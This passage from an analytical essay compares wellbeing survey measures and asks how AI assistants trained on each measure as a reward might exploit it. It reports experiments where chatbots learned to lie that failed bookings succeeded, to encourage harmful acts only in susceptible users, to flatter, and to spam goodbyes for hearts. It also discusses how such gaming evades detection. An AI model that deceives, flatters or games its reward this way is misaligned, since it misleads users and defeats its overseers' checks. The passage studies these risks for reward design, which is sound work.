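Even where life satisfaction responds more strongly than momentary affect to marriage, there are two possible explanations. Marriage may improve people's lives in ways that an average of their feelings from hour to hour doesn't capture, such as giving a couple plans they care about. Or people may believe that marriage makes a life go well, and report more satisfaction because they are married. The Australian survey asks about events after the wellbeing questions, so its list of events can't remind people of the wedding before they rate their wellbeing, but someone who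 married last month probably has it in mind anyway.

### A programme for mothers

A randomised programme gives a cleaner test than events such as marriage, which aren't assigned at random, provided that the programme improves lives. *Can Early Intervention Improve Maternal Well-Being?* (Doyle, Delaney and colleagues, 2017) used both kinds of measure to evaluate a programme for families in a disadvantaged part of Dublin. The researchers randomly assigned 233 pregnant women to a control group or to home visits of about an hour, planned for twice a month until the child started school. The visiting mentors gave parenting advice, helped with problems and encouraged mothers to look after themselves.

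When the children were between two and five, 101 of the mothers completed a day reconstruction and other questionnaires. Mothers who received the visits rated their happiness during the day at 4.03 out of 6, compared with 3.59 in the control group (*d* of about 0.4). They also reported being in a good mood for 76% of the previous day, compared with 71%, but this difference was significant only after adjusting for initial differences between the groups. Negative feelings, net affect and the share of unpleasant time (the U-index) did not differ significantly. Overall life satisfaction did not differ significantly either; 93% of the visited mothers and 89% of the control group were satisfied.

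Doyle and colleagues suggest that day reconstruction may be more sensitive because it avoids some of the biases in overall judgements. But the life satisfaction question was unlikely to detect an improvement. Mothers chose from four answers, which the main analysis reduced to satisfied or dissatisfied. Only nine mothers across the two groups were dissatisfied with life overall. Six of them were among the 55 control mothers, so the difference would have reached the 5% level only if no visited mothers had been dissatisfied. When the researchers used all four answers, the visited mothers were significantly more satisfied with life as a parent.

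The results for feelings are also statistically weak. Testing many outcomes makes it likely that some will appear significant by chance. After the researchers corrected for this, the difference in happiness was no longer significant, and the result for good mood yesterday was significant only at the looser 10% level.

Mothers knew whether they were receiving visits, so part of any difference could be a demand effect. Doyle and colleagues checked for defensive answers, such as denying ordinary frustrations of parenthood, and found them equally common in both groups. This makes a general difference in honesty less likely, but an encouraging mentor could still have taught mothers to remember their days more favourably.

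The Facebook experiment described earlier had the opposite result. Life satisfaction clearly rose, but momentary affect did not change significantly. Each kind of measure did better in one programme, and the one that did worse relied on noisy or coarse questions both times, so trials don't yet show that either kind is generally better at detecting an improvement.

### What people choose

Economists often judge how good something is for people by whether they choose it. Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones applied this test to wellbeing questions in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012). They described pairs of options, such as a job with higher pay and one that allowed more sleep, then asked people which they would choose and which would give them greater wellbeing. The two answers usually agreed. When they differed,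 it was partly because people cared about a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status, even when they didn't expect these to make them feel better or be more satisfied.

In 2014, the same four economists compared the measures using a real decision. They surveyed 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospital training posts they wanted, a ranking that helps determine where each new doctor works. The students predicted their wellbeing in each post and described features such as its prestige.

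Researchers can work out from a student's ranking how much of one feature she would give up for another. If her choices show that a better location makes up for a certain loss of prestige, a good wellbeing measure should imply a similar trade-off. None of the measures matched the choices exactly, but the trade-offs implied by the ladder and life satisfaction were closer than those implied by happiness, even when the researchers added up expected happiness over time. The two life evaluations also did as well as indices that combined several measures.

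These were predictions about future answers, and students can be wrong about what a post will be like. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald, 2022) instead compares answers people had already given with what they did next. It uses about 700,000 observations of tens of thousands of people in three countries over several decades. People who gave lower numbers for how they felt about their job, home or partner were more likely to leave later, and each point lower went with a roughly similar increase in the chance of leaving. Such a regular pattern would be hard to explain if people chose numbers haphazardly.

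Kaiser and Oswald mostly measured satisfaction with particular parts of life, so their results don't show that momentary mood would have predicted less. *The interplay of domain- and life satisfaction in predicting life events* describes more direct evidence from earlier work by Luhmann and Hennecke. They found that satisfaction consistently predicted whether people wanted to change their lives, while the effects of feelings were inconsistent.

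Kahneman's cold-water experiment, in which people chose the more painful trial because of how they remembered it, suggests caution about judging a measure by how well it predicts choices. If people base their decisions on remembered and overall judgements, those judgements will predict their decisions even when the decisions make their days worse. A desire theorist may not mind this, but for a hedonist, such predictions show only that people consult their evaluations before they act.

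### Survival and other people's reports

The best evidence for momentary affect comes from research on health. Andrew Steptoe and Jane Wardle (2011) studied 3,853 people in England, aged 52 to 79, who had rated their feelings several times during one day. They divided people into three equal groups by their average positive rating. Over about five years, 7.3% of the least positive group died, compared with 4.6% of the middle group and 3.6% of the most positive group.

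Part of the gap arose because healthier people feel better. After adjusting for illness, depressed mood, smoking and other differences, Steptoe and Wardle estimated that the most positive group had a 35% lower risk of dying at any given time than the least positive. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 4% to 56%. The researchers also could not rule out that undiagnosed illness had lowered people's mood.

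Whatever the explanation, a few mood ratings from one day helped predict survival over five years. They would be unlikely to do so if they reflected only passing events, such as an argument with a sister. But the study didn't compare mood with life satisfaction, so it doesn't show that mood is the better predictor of survival.

Nathan Hudson, Richard Lucas and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They asked people for overall reports of their wellbeing and for day reconstructions, then compared each measure with the people's health and with reports from friends, relatives or others who knew them well. The overall reports were at least as closely related to both as the day reconstructions were. Supporters of experiential measures had expected the reverse, because overall reports depend more on memory and general beliefs.

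Reliability may explain part of this result, because even a perfectly remembered day can be unusual, while an overall report covers many days. Averaging several reconstructed days per person would probably narrow any gap. Relying on informants may also favour overall reports, because a friend knows about the nurse's divorce and new job, and has heard her talk about her life over dinner, but wasn't there during most of her shifts.

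#### When two answers share a habit

A sceptic could explain much of the evidence for life evaluations by how people use rating scales. People who tend to pick high numbers will pick them for their lives, their jobs and their health, so the answers will correlate even if people's opinions of their lives have little to do with their health.

For example, suppose that 40% of the variation in an overall rating reflects how people's lives go, 20% reflects their habits in using number scales, and 40% is noise. Suppose too that a self-rating of health has the same make-up and, for simplicity, reflects the same differences between lives. The two ratings will correlate at 0.6, and a third of that correlation will come from the shared habits. If a friend with her own independent habits provides the health rating instead, the correlation falls to 0.4. An experiential measure that gets 40% of its variation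 from how lives go and 60% from noise will correlate at 0.4 with either health rating. The overall rating would therefore seem better than the experiential measure when checked against the self-rating of health, but the two would do equally well when checked against the friend's rating.

The informants' ratings in Hudson and colleagues' research are therefore a stronger test than a second questionnaire from the same person. Overall reports did at least as well on that test, so shared response habits are unlikely to explain all of their success. Friends' ratings aren't completely free of these habits, since someone who exaggerates on questionnaires may also exaggerate to friends.

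A habit of choosing high numbers also affects experiential measures, since averaging many ratings doesn't remove it. In the example, the experiential measure was unaffected only because we assumed so.

Other evidence avoids the objection. Kettlewell and colleagues compared each person with herself at other times, so a constant preference for high numbers can't explain why life satisfaction fell after separation. Leaving a job and dying are events rather than ratings, so the way someone uses numbers can't cause them. A change in how someone uses the scale would still be a problem. If getting married alters what she means by an 8, neither comparing her with her earlier answers nor random assignment will remove the shift.

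### A ranking for each criterion

The evidence supports ranking the measures differently for different purposes. The last column of the table shows which theory of wellbeing each test matters most for.

| Criterion | Order of the measures | Strength of the evidence | Theory it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Life evaluations and sampled mood both follow it; yes-or-no questions about yesterday miss gains among happier people | Strong as a correlation | Objective lists |
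| Having a job | Life evaluations first; reconstructed days show little or no gap | Fairly strong, but studies over time disagree | Desires, objective lists |
| Major life events | Life evaluations, then feelings over recent weeks | Fairly strong, though the periods differ | Life satisfaction, objective lists |
| Caring for a relative | No clear order | Weak | Objective lists |
| Programmes meant to help | No clear order | Weak | Depends on the programme's aim |
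| Choices and later moves | Life evaluations, then happiness | Moderate | Desires |
| Survival | Sampled positive mood predicts it; no direct comparison with life evaluations | Moderate, with the cause unclear | Objective lists |
| Informants' reports | Overall reports level with or ahead of day reconstruction | Moderate | Life satisfaction |
| How pleasant people's hours are | Experience sampling, then day reconstruction, then life evaluations | Follows mostly from what each one asks | Hedonism |

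Life evaluations do best on the largest number of criteria, but several criteria test much the same thing, so counting rows is a poor way to choose. A committed hedonist could reasonably consider only the last row. Someone who wants a score to reflect unemployment, separation and the choices people make has good reason to prefer the ladder or a life satisfaction question.

The main advantages of day reconstruction are practical. It covers a whole day without interrupting anyone and shows which activities produced the feelings. It is not clearly the best measure on any criterion, but for a company that wants to know why users' days are going badly, these advantages may matter more than a slightly higher correlation with health.

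All of this evidence comes from people whose answers no system was being trained to influence. The ladder follows employment in surveys partly because few people have a reason to change unemployed people's answers without finding them work. If a system learned to do that, the gap in scores between employed and unemployed users could shrink even if just as many were out of work. A company could check for this by testing whether low scores still predict separations and job moves as well among its users as among people who don't use the assistant.

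## What happens when a system is trained on each measure

Suppose an assistant sometimes ends a chat by praising the user during training. Training strengthens this habit only if scores after praise are higher on average, and by enough to stand out from other variation in scores. Habits with large, reliable effects on the score therefore take hold first, whether or not they help anyone.

### How many answers it takes to learn a habit

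Researchers use a rule of thumb to decide how many people a trial needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* between two groups, they need about

*n* ≈ 16 ÷ *d*²

people in each group. An effect of 0.5 takes 64 people in each, an effect of 0.1 takes 1,600, and an effect of 0.02 takes 40,000.

Training adjusts the system slightly after every batch of scores instead of running separate trials, but the arithmetic is similar. Over *n* conversations, the adjustments that reflect a habit's real effect add up in proportion to *n* × *d*. The adjustments due to noise partly cancel, so their total grows only in proportion to √*n*. The real effect dominates once *n* × *d* is well above √*n*, which again takes a number of conversations proportional to 1/*d*².

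In the nurse's example, praise raised her mood at the end of the chat by 1.5 points. If mood ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, that is a *d* of 1, and 16 people in each group are enough to detect it. The same praise would add about 0.2 points to a ladder answer given immediately, a *d* of 0.1, and detecting that takes 1,600 people in each group. A few weeks later, the mood would have passed and the praise would no longer affect her answer.

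The benefit of useful advice is also hard to detect after a few weeks. In the UK trial of personal advice, the benefit over a hobby chat was only 0.04 standard deviations even at the favourable end of the interval, and detecting an effect that small would take 10,000 people in each group. An assistant rewarded on end-of-chat mood would therefore learn to praise people long before one rewarded on a later ladder score learned much.

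A ladder answer at the end of the month may also follow 20 conversations and hundreds of replies, so it is hard to tell which of them affected the score. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem. If a company added a mood rating after each chat to speed up learning from a monthly ladder, the assistant would probably learn mostly from the mood ratings.

Praise also has an advantage because training can reinforce only what the system already tries. Any chatbot will sometimes produce a compliment, which takes one sentence. Helping the nurse with her manager takes several good questions, some knowledge of her contract and a plan she is willing to carry out.

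### Why noise does not protect users

A system could learn to exploit even a slow, noisy measure, because large companies can collect a great many answers. Services that offer AI companions have hundreds of millions of users between them, according to Kirk and colleagues. Suppose a service with 100 million users invites 1% of them each month to rate their lives four weeks after a chat. If 30% of those answer, it would have 300,000 answers a month, enough to detect an effect of about 0.01. The same answers can test many habits at once, since each user's conversations differ in many ways.

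Companies already detect smaller effects than that. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared versions of Meta's chatbot by how often users put a heart on a message. About one message in a thousand received one. With at least a million prompts for each version, the researchers could detect a rise from 0.100% to 0.110%, a *d* of about 0.003.

Waiting four weeks for an answer is not much of an obstacle either. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The company released eight new versions between August 2024 and April 2025, about one a month, and tested each for seven days. A four-week follow-up might double the length of that cycle. Noise and delay would then postpone exploitation of a ladder score by months but would not prevent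 it.

Noise slows the learning of useful and harmful habits equally, so it doesn't favour honest help. Delay is more useful, because it removes the effects of passing moods from the score. After four weeks, a higher ladder score should mostly reflect lasting improvements in people's lives and lasting changes in how they use the scale. The system can't distinguish between these, so it will learn to produce whichever raises the score more reliably.

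### Systems trained on approval

No company has publicly reported training a deployed assistant on life evaluations, sampled mood or reconstructed days. The closest evidence comes from systems trained on signs of approval, such as a thumbs-up.

#### Simulated users

In an early experiment, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models that played the users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). In one setting, the assistant had to book tickets with a tool that failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. The original model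 behaved well in almost all of these situations, and the harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training.

The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from what they wrote, and gave harmful encouragement only to them and sensible advice to everyone else.

Targeting of this kind would be hard to see in average wellbeing scores. Suppose flattery raises the ladder answers of 2% of users by one point and does nothing for the rest. The overall average rises by 0.02 points, or 0.01 standard deviations, and a company would need about 160,000 people in each group to detect the change. Among the susceptible users, the effect is 0.5 standard deviations, which takes 64 people in each group to detect. A sample of 3,200 users per group would include that many susceptible users. The system could therefore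 learn to flatter them from a fiftieth of the data the company would need to notice, provided something in users' messages indicated who was susceptible.

Safeguards during training only partly worked. When Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling. Adding standard safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, although it improved the model's scores on tests for sycophancy (flattery and unjustified agreement) and toxic language.

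The experiment is limited because the researchers wrote the simulated users so that some would reward bad behaviour, and because small models from 2024 are a poor guide to current ones. It also provides little evidence about slow rewards. When the researchers trained the model for approval over conversations of up to ten steps, the training was unstable and produced no more harm than training over one or two steps. They blamed their method for this and expected manipulation to become more effective as methods improved.

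#### The ChatGPT rollback

The best-known case with real users followed in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter people and agree with them too readily. OpenAI later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent information. The company said each change had looked beneficial on its own. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes its view that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

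OpenAI withdrew the update after three days. According to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, neither the usual evaluations nor small user tests had revealed a problem, although some expert testers had been uneasy about the model's style. The user tests relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the company had just added to the reward. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on a test of approval. Likewise, an assistant that had learned to raise mood ratings would do well if the company also used those ratings to test it.

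In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In August 2025, it said that it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness as well as whether people liked an answer at the time. Satisfaction with a chatbot is not the same as satisfaction with life, but a company that measures satisfaction with its chatbot over months could easily add a question about life satisfaction.

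#### Hearts and goodbyes

Han and colleagues give the most detailed account of what happens when a company trains on a pleasant reaction. They chose hearts partly because hearts seemed to predict continued use. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week.

Researchers trained a model to predict whether a chatbot's reply would get a heart, then used its predictions as one of three rewards for training the chatbot, alongside helpfulness and safety. The version with the largest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the original, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. As the chatbot learned to say goodbye, the share of its replies containing "bye" rose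 from 0.7% to 2.8%. It sometimes said goodbye at every turn to people who were still talking to it.

Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. When one user reported a bad day, the reply with the higher predicted score left out the closing question about what was on the user's mind and offered reassurance and a list of resources. Rewarding an assistant for the user's mood at the end of a chat would create the same incentive to avoid the nurse's conflict.

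Nie and colleagues later found similar faults in predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up. People tended to give one at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and seldom gave one when the assistant asked an early question to clarify what they needed. The researchers concluded that the predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward and used them only to help choose training examples.

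### Asking weeks later

To address these problems, Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer at least one opt-in mode that optimises for long-term wellbeing. Users could choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge who carries out requests, a collaborator who thinks with them or a coach who challenges them. When the assistant disagreed with them, it would briefly explain why, and they could overrule it. The company would follow up with users days or weeks later, at first only to evaluate the mode.

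They expect the objection that such follow-ups are too noisy, too sparse and too intrusive to train on. They reply that companies already train on engagement and similar signals, that this also affects people's lives in the long run, and that nobody audits those effects. The earlier arithmetic supports them on noise, since the company would again have 300,000 answers if 1% of 100 million users opted in and 30% of those answered.

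People who choose a coach and then answer a survey about it are probably more determined to change than those who do neither, and might have improved anyway. To compare versions of the assistant fairly, the company would have to assign them at random among the people who opted in. If the nurse agrees to an assistant that challenges her, she also hasn't necessarily agreed to one that changes what she means by a 7 on the survey.

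A company that wants quick feedback might ask users at the end of the chat whether the advice will help in the long run. In *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026), teachers, counsellors and other experienced advisers judged replies to people struggling with self-discipline. In one comparison, human-written comments revised by AI ranked best overall, but revised GPT-4o replies ranked best for long-term benefit. Rewards based on these two questions would therefore teach somewhat different advice. Both answers are still predictions made within minutes of reading the advice, and an assistant could learn to give advice that only sounds as if it will help.

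### When a model predicts the answer

A company could also have software do the predicting. Anderson and colleagues suggest "value models", which predict how a conversation will turn out from what has been said so far. Such a model would be trained on old transcripts and the answers those users gave weeks later. It could then score each new reply immediately.

One way of using the predictions, which Anderson and colleagues recommend, keeps the real answer in charge. In potential-based shaping, a method from 1999, the system receives any change in the prediction as an immediate reward. When the real answer arrives, the system also receives the difference between that answer and the last prediction. Suppose that the model predicts a ladder score of 7.0 for the nurse, and the assistant's praise raises the prediction to 7.6. Four weeks later she answers 7. The total is

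(7.6 − 7.0) + (7.0 − 7.6) = 0

The praise earns 0.6 at first and loses it later, so it has no lasting advantage. But the correction works only if she answers. If 30% of users answer, and the company keeps the immediate rewards for everyone, praise retains 0.42 on average. The company could train only on users who answer, but then the assistant might gain by discouraging unhappy users from answering. And if the ladder answer is too high, the error carries over into the reward. As Anderson and colleagues point out, shaping helps to assign credit but not to choose the goal.

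The simpler way is to train on the predictions alone, as Han and colleagues did with hearts. Their training covered roughly 1.3 million prompts in one or two days, and none of the scores required an answer from a user. Training on predicted ladder scores could be just as fast, even though actual scores take weeks to collect.

Using a predicted score would also give the assistant a new way to raise its reward. In the equation for the nurse's ladder score, the number she reports could rise because of a change in her life, her mood or how she uses the scale. A predicted score depends on the text of the conversation, so it can rise even when all three stay the same and she would still answer 7.

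For example, people who chat about holidays probably rate their lives higher than people who chat about debts. A value model could predict ladder scores fairly well from the topic alone, and an assistant rewarded on the prediction could then steer people from debts to holidays. Nie and colleagues saw a similar shortcut in models that predicted users' reactions from the type of conversation instead of the quality of the reply. The assistant could also raise the prediction by asking users to list three things they are grateful for, because their cheerful answers would make the transcript look like a contented person's.

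Testing the predictions in advance would not rule this out. Before Han and colleagues trained on predicted hearts, they compared predicted and actual reactions across ten versions of the chatbot and found a correlation of 0.95. But none of those versions had learned to raise the prediction. A version that later learned to do so sometimes replied with goodbyes that no user wanted.

Nie and colleagues report a plainer failure. They could not measure engagement reply by reply, so they trained reward models to score replies. The reward model for ordinary users' conversations scored one new version's replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, far more than usual. A second reward model, for internal conversations, did so in only 43.7%. When real users received the new version, their depth of engagement fell by 2.9%.

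Retraining on fresh answers can limit the damage. One of Nie and colleagues' reward models predicted people's preferences in live chats from later months barely better than chance, but retraining on new data brought it back to about 65% accuracy. Another approach is to train directly on what people do. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a video recommender, describes its earlier reward model as susceptible to this kind of gaming. Training on users' reactions raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for the reward model. But while viewers quickly show whether they like a video, a company training on ladder ratings has to wait for them or predict them.

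### Five rewards compared

The table compares five rewards, assuming that the company uses real answers, not predictions. The number of people in each group comes from applying the 16/*d*² rule to the effects of praise estimated in earlier sections, with standard deviations of 1.5 for a mood rating, 1 for a day's average and 2 for the ladder. A single compliment should have no effect on a ladder answer weeks later, so the last row assumes an effect of 0.02 from a slow change in how users judge their lives. All entries are inferences from surveys, laboratory work and trials of chatbots not trained on these measures.

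| Reward | Learning speed | Main route of manipulation | How long the false gain lasts | Ease of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood at the end of a chat | Fastest: about 16 people in each group | Praise just before the rating; avoiding painful subjects | Minutes, perhaps hours | Easy: ask again at a random time later that day |
| Experience sampling at random times | Slow: about 16,000 | More hours of use; fewer answers on bad days; a habit of high numbers | As long as the heavy use or the habit lasts | Moderate: track missed prompts and hours of use against a comparison group |
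| Day reconstruction | Uncertain: about 250 to 10,000 | Pleasant endings; talking over the day before the user rates it | Unknown for feelings; at least a week for planted facts | Moderate: compare with random prompts from the same day |
| Ladder straight after a chat | Fairly fast: about 1,600 | Reminders of what is going well; the wish to please | Probably until the mood or topic passes | Fairly easy: have separate software ask on another day |
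| Ladder weeks later | Slowest: about 40,000, plus the wait | A lasting change in comparisons or in what the steps mean | Possibly months | Hard: needs fixed descriptions of other people's lives, or facts about the user's own |

The range for day reconstruction is wide because the effect of praise depends on how much people judge an hour by its end. Praise in the last ten minutes has a *d* of 0.25 if people judge the hour entirely by its best moment and its end, and about 0.04 if they remember the whole hour accurately. An experiment that measured this tendency for conversations would settle whether day reconstruction is closer to a mood rating or to random sampling.

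Manipulation that a system can learn quickly also tends to be easy to catch. If an assistant flatters people before they rate their mood, the gain is gone by the evening, and asking them again then reveals it. Learning to gradually change what users count as a good life takes far more data, but once their standards have changed, asking again gives the same inflated answer. A company that switched from rewarding mood at the end of a chat to rewarding a later rating on the life-evaluation ladder would probably get less manipulation overall but fail to detect a larger share of it.

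### Combining the measures

Since the measures fail in different ways, a company might reward an assistant on several of them. How well this works depends on which ones it chooses and how it combines them. The table below gives the invented nurse example in standard deviations. It pessimistically assumes that the effect of praise on how she uses the ladder lasts for weeks.

| | Mood at the end of the chat | Random samples | Ladder weeks later |
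|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with the conflict | −0.03 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Ending on praise | 1.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

If the company averages end-of-chat mood with the later ladder, praise earns 0.57 and helping earns about 0.09. Helping scores higher on the ladder, but praise has a much larger advantage on mood. A stricter rule would reward the assistant only for the smaller of the two gains, so that it must do well on both. Under that rule, praise earns 0.10 and helping scores −0.03, because a difficult conversation leaves the nurse slightly tense. The rule therefore penalises help that is uncomfortable at the time.

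Replacing end-of-chat mood with random samples of mood solves both problems. If the reward is the average of the two gains, helping earns about 0.18 and praise about 0.07. If it is the smaller of the two gains, helping earns 0.15 and praise 0.03. The combination works because helping earns more than praise on each measure, so combining measures can't substitute for choosing them well.

Han and colleagues added the rewards together, and the goodbyes still earned reward. They suggest instead counting hearts only for replies that already score highly on helpfulness. Similarly, a pleasant mood could count only when the later ladder rating has also risen. That would stop praise from earning a reward through mood alone, although it would not reward help that lowers mood.

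Comparing the measures also helps expose manipulation. If end-of-chat mood rises by a standard deviation while random samples and later ladder scores hardly move, the assistant is probably improving little besides mood at the end of the chat. Nie and colleagues now treat a wide gap between their two reward models as a warning. They also try to keep a new version's win rate in comparisons below 65%, because they think a higher rate probably means the version is exploiting the scores.

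Such a warning should go to people and stay out of the reward. If training penalises the gap, the assistant can learn other ways to close it, just as the booking assistant learned to discourage travel once lying no longer earned reward. It might flatter users a little less and lower their standards instead, so that mood and ladder ratings rise together.

Comparing the measures fails completely when one cause raises every answer. Suppose an assistant responds to high scores with delight until its users give scores 0.3 standard deviations higher on every question. Mood, random samples, reconstructed days and the ladder all rise equally, so the average gain and the smallest gain are both 0.3, which is more than the reward for helping users under any of these rules. A company would probably take the agreement of four measures as strong evidence that its users' lives had improved.

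A demand effect of this kind is the most likely cause, since a wish to please the assistant can influence answers to any question. Scale recalibration affects the two measures less evenly. If the nurse imagines a more modest best possible life, her ladder score rises, but she has no obvious reason to rate an hour on the ward differently. An assistant that talks with her about both her prospects and her feelings could still change how she uses both scales.

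Asking the nurse more questions would not help, because she would be answering those too. The company would need information that doesn't depend on how she uses numbers, such as whether her shifts changed, whether she still meets her friends, or how a friend thinks she is doing. But an assistant rewarded whenever users change their shifts might push people to change shifts that suited them, so the company would have to leave at least some of this information out of the reward and use it only to check the reward.
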